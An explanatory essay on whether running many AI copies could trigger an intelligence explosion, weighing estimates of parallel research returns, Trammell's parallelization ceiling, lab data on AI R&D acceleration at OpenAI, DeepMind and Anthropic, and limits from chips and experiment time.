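Tom Davidson used a λ of about 0.7 in a 2023 model of how quickly AI might take off, which is within the range economists use for human research. In later work at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, Davidson and Tom Houlden focused on *r*, which they estimated to be between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They based this mainly on how fast algorithms had improved as the research workforce grew. Separately, they guessed that fully automated AI research would initially speed up software progress by 2 to 32 times.

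The range for *r* is consistent with both an explosion and a fizzle. The initial speed-up also looks modest compared with the number of copies developers could run. In the equation, a thousand times as many researchers produce an eightfold speed-up, near the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range, when λ is only 0.3.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, illustrates even more clearly how adding researchers can speed up research by much less than their number grows. In March 2027, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of an AI that is excellent at programming, doing the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up 30 times. Yet algorithms improve only 4 times as fast as before. By September, the company has 300,000 copies of a better model running at 50 times human speed, and progress is 50 times as fast.

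Between those two dates, the number of copies rises by half and their speed by two thirds, while the pace of research rises more than twelvefold. Even in this forecast, the best-known one of an explosion, nearly all of the gain comes from better copies, which can now choose research directions as well as write code. The group's later AI Futures Model also treats skill at choosing directions, called research taste, separately from the amount of coding the copies do.

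Making researchers faster also differs from adding more of them, although many discussions combine the two. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the returns to faster thought separately from the returns to more thought in parallel. Ten researchers lose some effort to meetings and duplicated work, which one researcher working ten times as fast avoids. With a λ of 0.5, it would take a hundred ordinary researchers to match that one.

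### Can enough researchers do a year's work in a minute?

The growth equation sets no upper limit on the speed of research. With a λ of 0.5, it implies that a laboratory with about 280 billion times as many researchers could do a year's research in one minute. That number is absurd, and the prediction would fail even with that many researchers, because many single experiments take longer than a minute.

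The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that forecasters have left out a limit on how much adding researchers can speed up research. A country that doubles all its farms and factories can at least double their output by doing the same things twice. Doubling its research laboratories might not double useful research, because a second copy of the same paper is nearly worthless. Extra researchers help only if they can find different useful work to do at the same time and then combine the results.

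Trammell gives the example of a team trying to lower the cost of making robots in a factory. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, the factory won't be twice as productive ten minutes later. Somebody has to find an improvement, install it and test it, and a large gain will probably take several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would speed this up, because the engineers could test many improvements at once.

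Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean whatever lets people or AIs divide research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. The effective amount of research then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. If a company has a million AI copies but can coordinate only 20,000, it makes the same progress as it would with 20,000.

Large teams of agents have already run into limits, on a small scale, on how much computation one project can use at once. Cursor raised its limit by reorganising its coding agents. Trammell cites Anthropic's work on agent teams as an example of technology that raises this limit.

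What happens after AI takes over research depends on how quickly this technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the ceiling doesn't matter and the standard equation gives the right answer.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow, but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

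As with Amdahl's law, researchers can't tell from small experiments whether the speed-up has a ceiling or λ is low. With a low λ, a developer can still reach any speed-up by adding enough copies, but under a ceiling, extra copies eventually add nothing until someone improves the tools.

Trammell thinks parallelization technology mostly kept up in the past, when the number of researchers grew slowly, and still thinks automated research will probably produce an explosion. Copies may well start with a large advantage because they are easier to coordinate than people. This would raise the number of researchers a laboratory can use once, but that limit would have to rise again for further copies to help.

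#### Einstein and Bohr

The similarity between copies further limits how much they can speed up research. Trammell remarks that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Einstein helped to found quantum theory but never accepted that it was complete, and a hundred Einsteins would have shared his doubts. Bohr spent years answering his objections.

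Measurements show that copies of current models make correlated errors. Until developers make copies more varied, as Trammell expects they eventually will, the number of copies in a forecast overstates the number of independent researchers, at least for work that depends on judgement.

#### Measuring the ceiling

Hardly anyone has tried to measure how much adding agents speeds up research. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, such as making NanoGPT train more efficiently. NanoGPT is a small language model with public code, so experiments on it are short and cheap. Researchers could see at what group size agents begin to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools change that size.

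λ is hard to separate from β. A large group makes more progress than a small one, so it also reaches the harder ideas sooner, and either λ or β could explain why its progress slows. One way around this is to compare how long each group takes to reach the same result. If a hundred agents take a tenth as long as one agent, λ is 0.5 over that range, since both faced the same ideas.

A good result on NanoGPT would still overstate how much agents could speed up research on the largest models. An agent can go through hundreds of rounds in a week if each result takes minutes, but not if it has to wait a month for a training run.

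### Naam's doubts and Ord's estimate

Naam is sceptical that even millions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. Naam compares the gains from extra agents in published experiments with the gains that forecasters of an intelligence explosion assume, for 100 agents and for a billion. On harder problems, the measured gains shrink very quickly and sometimes stop. At a billion agents, the curves for measured and assumed gains are orders of magnitude apart.

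The gap at a billion agents is mostly extrapolation, because nobody has tested close to that many. Naam acknowledges that there is less experimental data than one would like and expects to revise the conclusion as more arrives. The curves and the growth equation also don't separate how fast the agents work from which ideas they can produce. A team that only works faster will still speed up research if it consists mainly of steps that one copy could do given time, but speed won't be enough if progress depends on ideas that the model can't produce at all.

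In an earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the whole feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam calls the calibration tentative, and the estimate applies to today's loop, in which people still do a large part of the work. Naam expects AI to keep improving very quickly compared with other technologies, but expects no sudden explosion soon.

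Toby Ord reached a different estimate. According to Clark, Ord had hoped that λ would be lower for AI agents, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely, but found that it wasn't. In the growth equation, if β is around 0.5, a λ of 0.2 or 0.3 would have ruled out an explosion driven by copies alone, while Ord's range of 0.5 to 0.7 leaves one possible.

The estimate does little more than leave open the possibility of an intelligence explosion. It comes from small teams working on tasks where a single agent can also make progress, and a forecast has to extrapolate it to teams thousands of times larger. Ord was already doubtful before the estimate. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he thought recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an explosion, though he stressed the "probably".

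Ord and Naam disagree less than they first appear to. Suppose a thousand agents are worth one agent with 32 times the tokens, as a λ of 0.5 implies. If each doubling of tokens adds two percentage points to a benchmark score, the thousand agents score only ten points higher than one agent, which looks like steeply diminishing returns. But for a laboratory that can already solve its problems and wants to solve them sooner, the same thousand agents provide a 32-fold speed-up.

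### What the laboratories have measured

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own research, which should eventually be better evidence than curves or equations. So far the figures are hard to interpret, because they mostly measure activity, such as tokens and lines of code, rather than the progress forecasters want to know about.

#### OpenAI

Naam cites OpenAI figures showing that token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Taken literally, this gives an exponent λ of 0.1, since 124^0.1 is about 1.6. A λ that low would make huge numbers of copies nearly useless for research.

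That reading is too pessimistic because the agents did almost no work at first. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. If their working time had also grown 124-fold, they would have started at 0.025 days for every human day. Total labour, including the human day, would then have grown only fourfold, from 1.025 to 4.1 days. A 1.6-fold rise in experiments from four times the labour gives an exponent of about 0.34.

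Even 0.34 is a rough estimate. An agent's working day may be worth much less than a person's, or more. OpenAI's computing power also grew over the period, which alone would have allowed more experiments. But agents may have helped researchers choose better experiments, which a count of experiments doesn't measure.

OpenAI's other findings suggest where people still slow the work down. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. In the last six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. But agents have removed some bottlenecks. Attendance fell at several teams' sessions for helping researchers fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

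Thomas Kwa raises the same issue about code in his analysis of research at Anthropic. Suppose researchers spend half their time programming and every project needs the same mix of programming and other work. Even if programming became instant, they could finish at most twice as many projects. If a company's code output far more than doubles, its researchers are either using code in place of other work, perhaps by testing ideas they would once have thought through and rejected, or writing code that matters less. In either case, research speeds up by less than code output does.

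#### Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The following month, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

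The two statements may be compatible. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more research labour each year just to keep its pace. AI can then produce a large part of the gains while progress, measured from outside, continues at the old rate. Naam notes that Anthropic has described more powerful AI as key to maintaining the current pace of progress.

#### Anthropic

The strongest evidence of an actual speed-up comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of work inside the company, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

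*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The estimate uses an index that combines many benchmarks and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

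METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may be smaller on messier work (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress implies a much larger change in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from such a doubling. AI capabilities depend on better algorithms and on more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

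Better algorithms need both research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the rate at which algorithms improve takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. A faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates a tenfold increase in effective labour, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold increase.

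Cotra's comparison is with a researcher who gets ten days for every day that passes outside, not with a researcher who has become a team of ten. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring any number of people. In the growth equation, with a λ of 0.5, it would take a hundred times as many staff. Cotra's doubt fits Trammell's ceiling better than the equation, in which some number of staff would always be enough.

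None of this isolates the effect of running many copies. Anthropic's researchers use agents that are faster than people at some tasks and better at others, and they also run more of them. METR saw no obvious bottleneck or strong diminishing returns ahead, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses. METR's assessment counts against the more pessimistic readings of OpenAI's figures, and Naam wrote both essays before it was published. It is weaker evidence about a workforce a thousand times larger, because no company has tried one.

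OpenAI also shows signs of acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well 13 of the company's models predict a fixed sample of its code. The measure is log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Larger training runs also lower log-perplexity, so the faster decline doesn't show how much AI agents contributed.

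### Chips and waiting time

AI copies need chips both to run on and for their experiments, so a laboratory that uses more of its chips to run copies has fewer left to test their ideas. The growth equation leaves out this tradeoff and treats the thousandfold workforce as having everything it needs to do research.

Cotra's assumption that labour and experiment computing matter equally gives a rough idea of the cost. If the number of researchers rises a thousandfold and the computing power for experiments stays the same, the pace of algorithmic progress rises by only the square root of the figures in the table above:

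| λ | Speed-up if experiments grow too | Speed-up with the same chips for experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8× | 2.8× |
| 0.5 | 32× | 5.6× |
| 0.7 | 126× | 11× |

Using the square root assumes that researchers can partly make up for missing experiments by thinking harder. If every idea needs its own test of a fixed size, extra thinking can't replace experiments, and a laboratory already using all its chips gains nothing from more copies of the AI.

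An episode at OpenAI suggests that its researchers always have more experiments waiting than chips to run them on. In August 2026, the company restricted where people could work with its Astra model. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips.

More chips would relieve the shortage of computing power but wouldn't make any one experiment finish sooner, because each step of a training run starts from the result of the one before. Suppose every round of research takes three days of thought and then two days of testing, and each round depends on the last. Unlimited researchers could at best cut the thinking time to zero, which would make the work 2.5 times as fast. A larger speedup would require faster chips, smaller tests that still predict full-scale results, or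 fewer rounds.

A laboratory can't avoid running experiments in rounds by testing everything at once. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion weights, each of which can take only two values. There would be 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, and storing them all on today's devices would take far more room than the observable universe contains. Researchers have to choose what to try, and they choose better once they have seen earlier results.

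Outside computing, experiments can be even slower. In a paper Clark quotes, Google DeepMind researchers expect AI scientists to run short of physical resources and tests long before they run short of promising ideas. A thousand copies can propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but each trial still needs patients and takes months.

These limits are the main reason forecasts give so much weight to cleverer copies. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement instead of one in twenty, the laboratory can make the same progress with half the chips and in fewer rounds of experiments. Adding copies with the same research taste doesn't directly raise this success rate. The copies could compare notes before choosing what to test, but that won't help if they all favour the same unpromising experiment.
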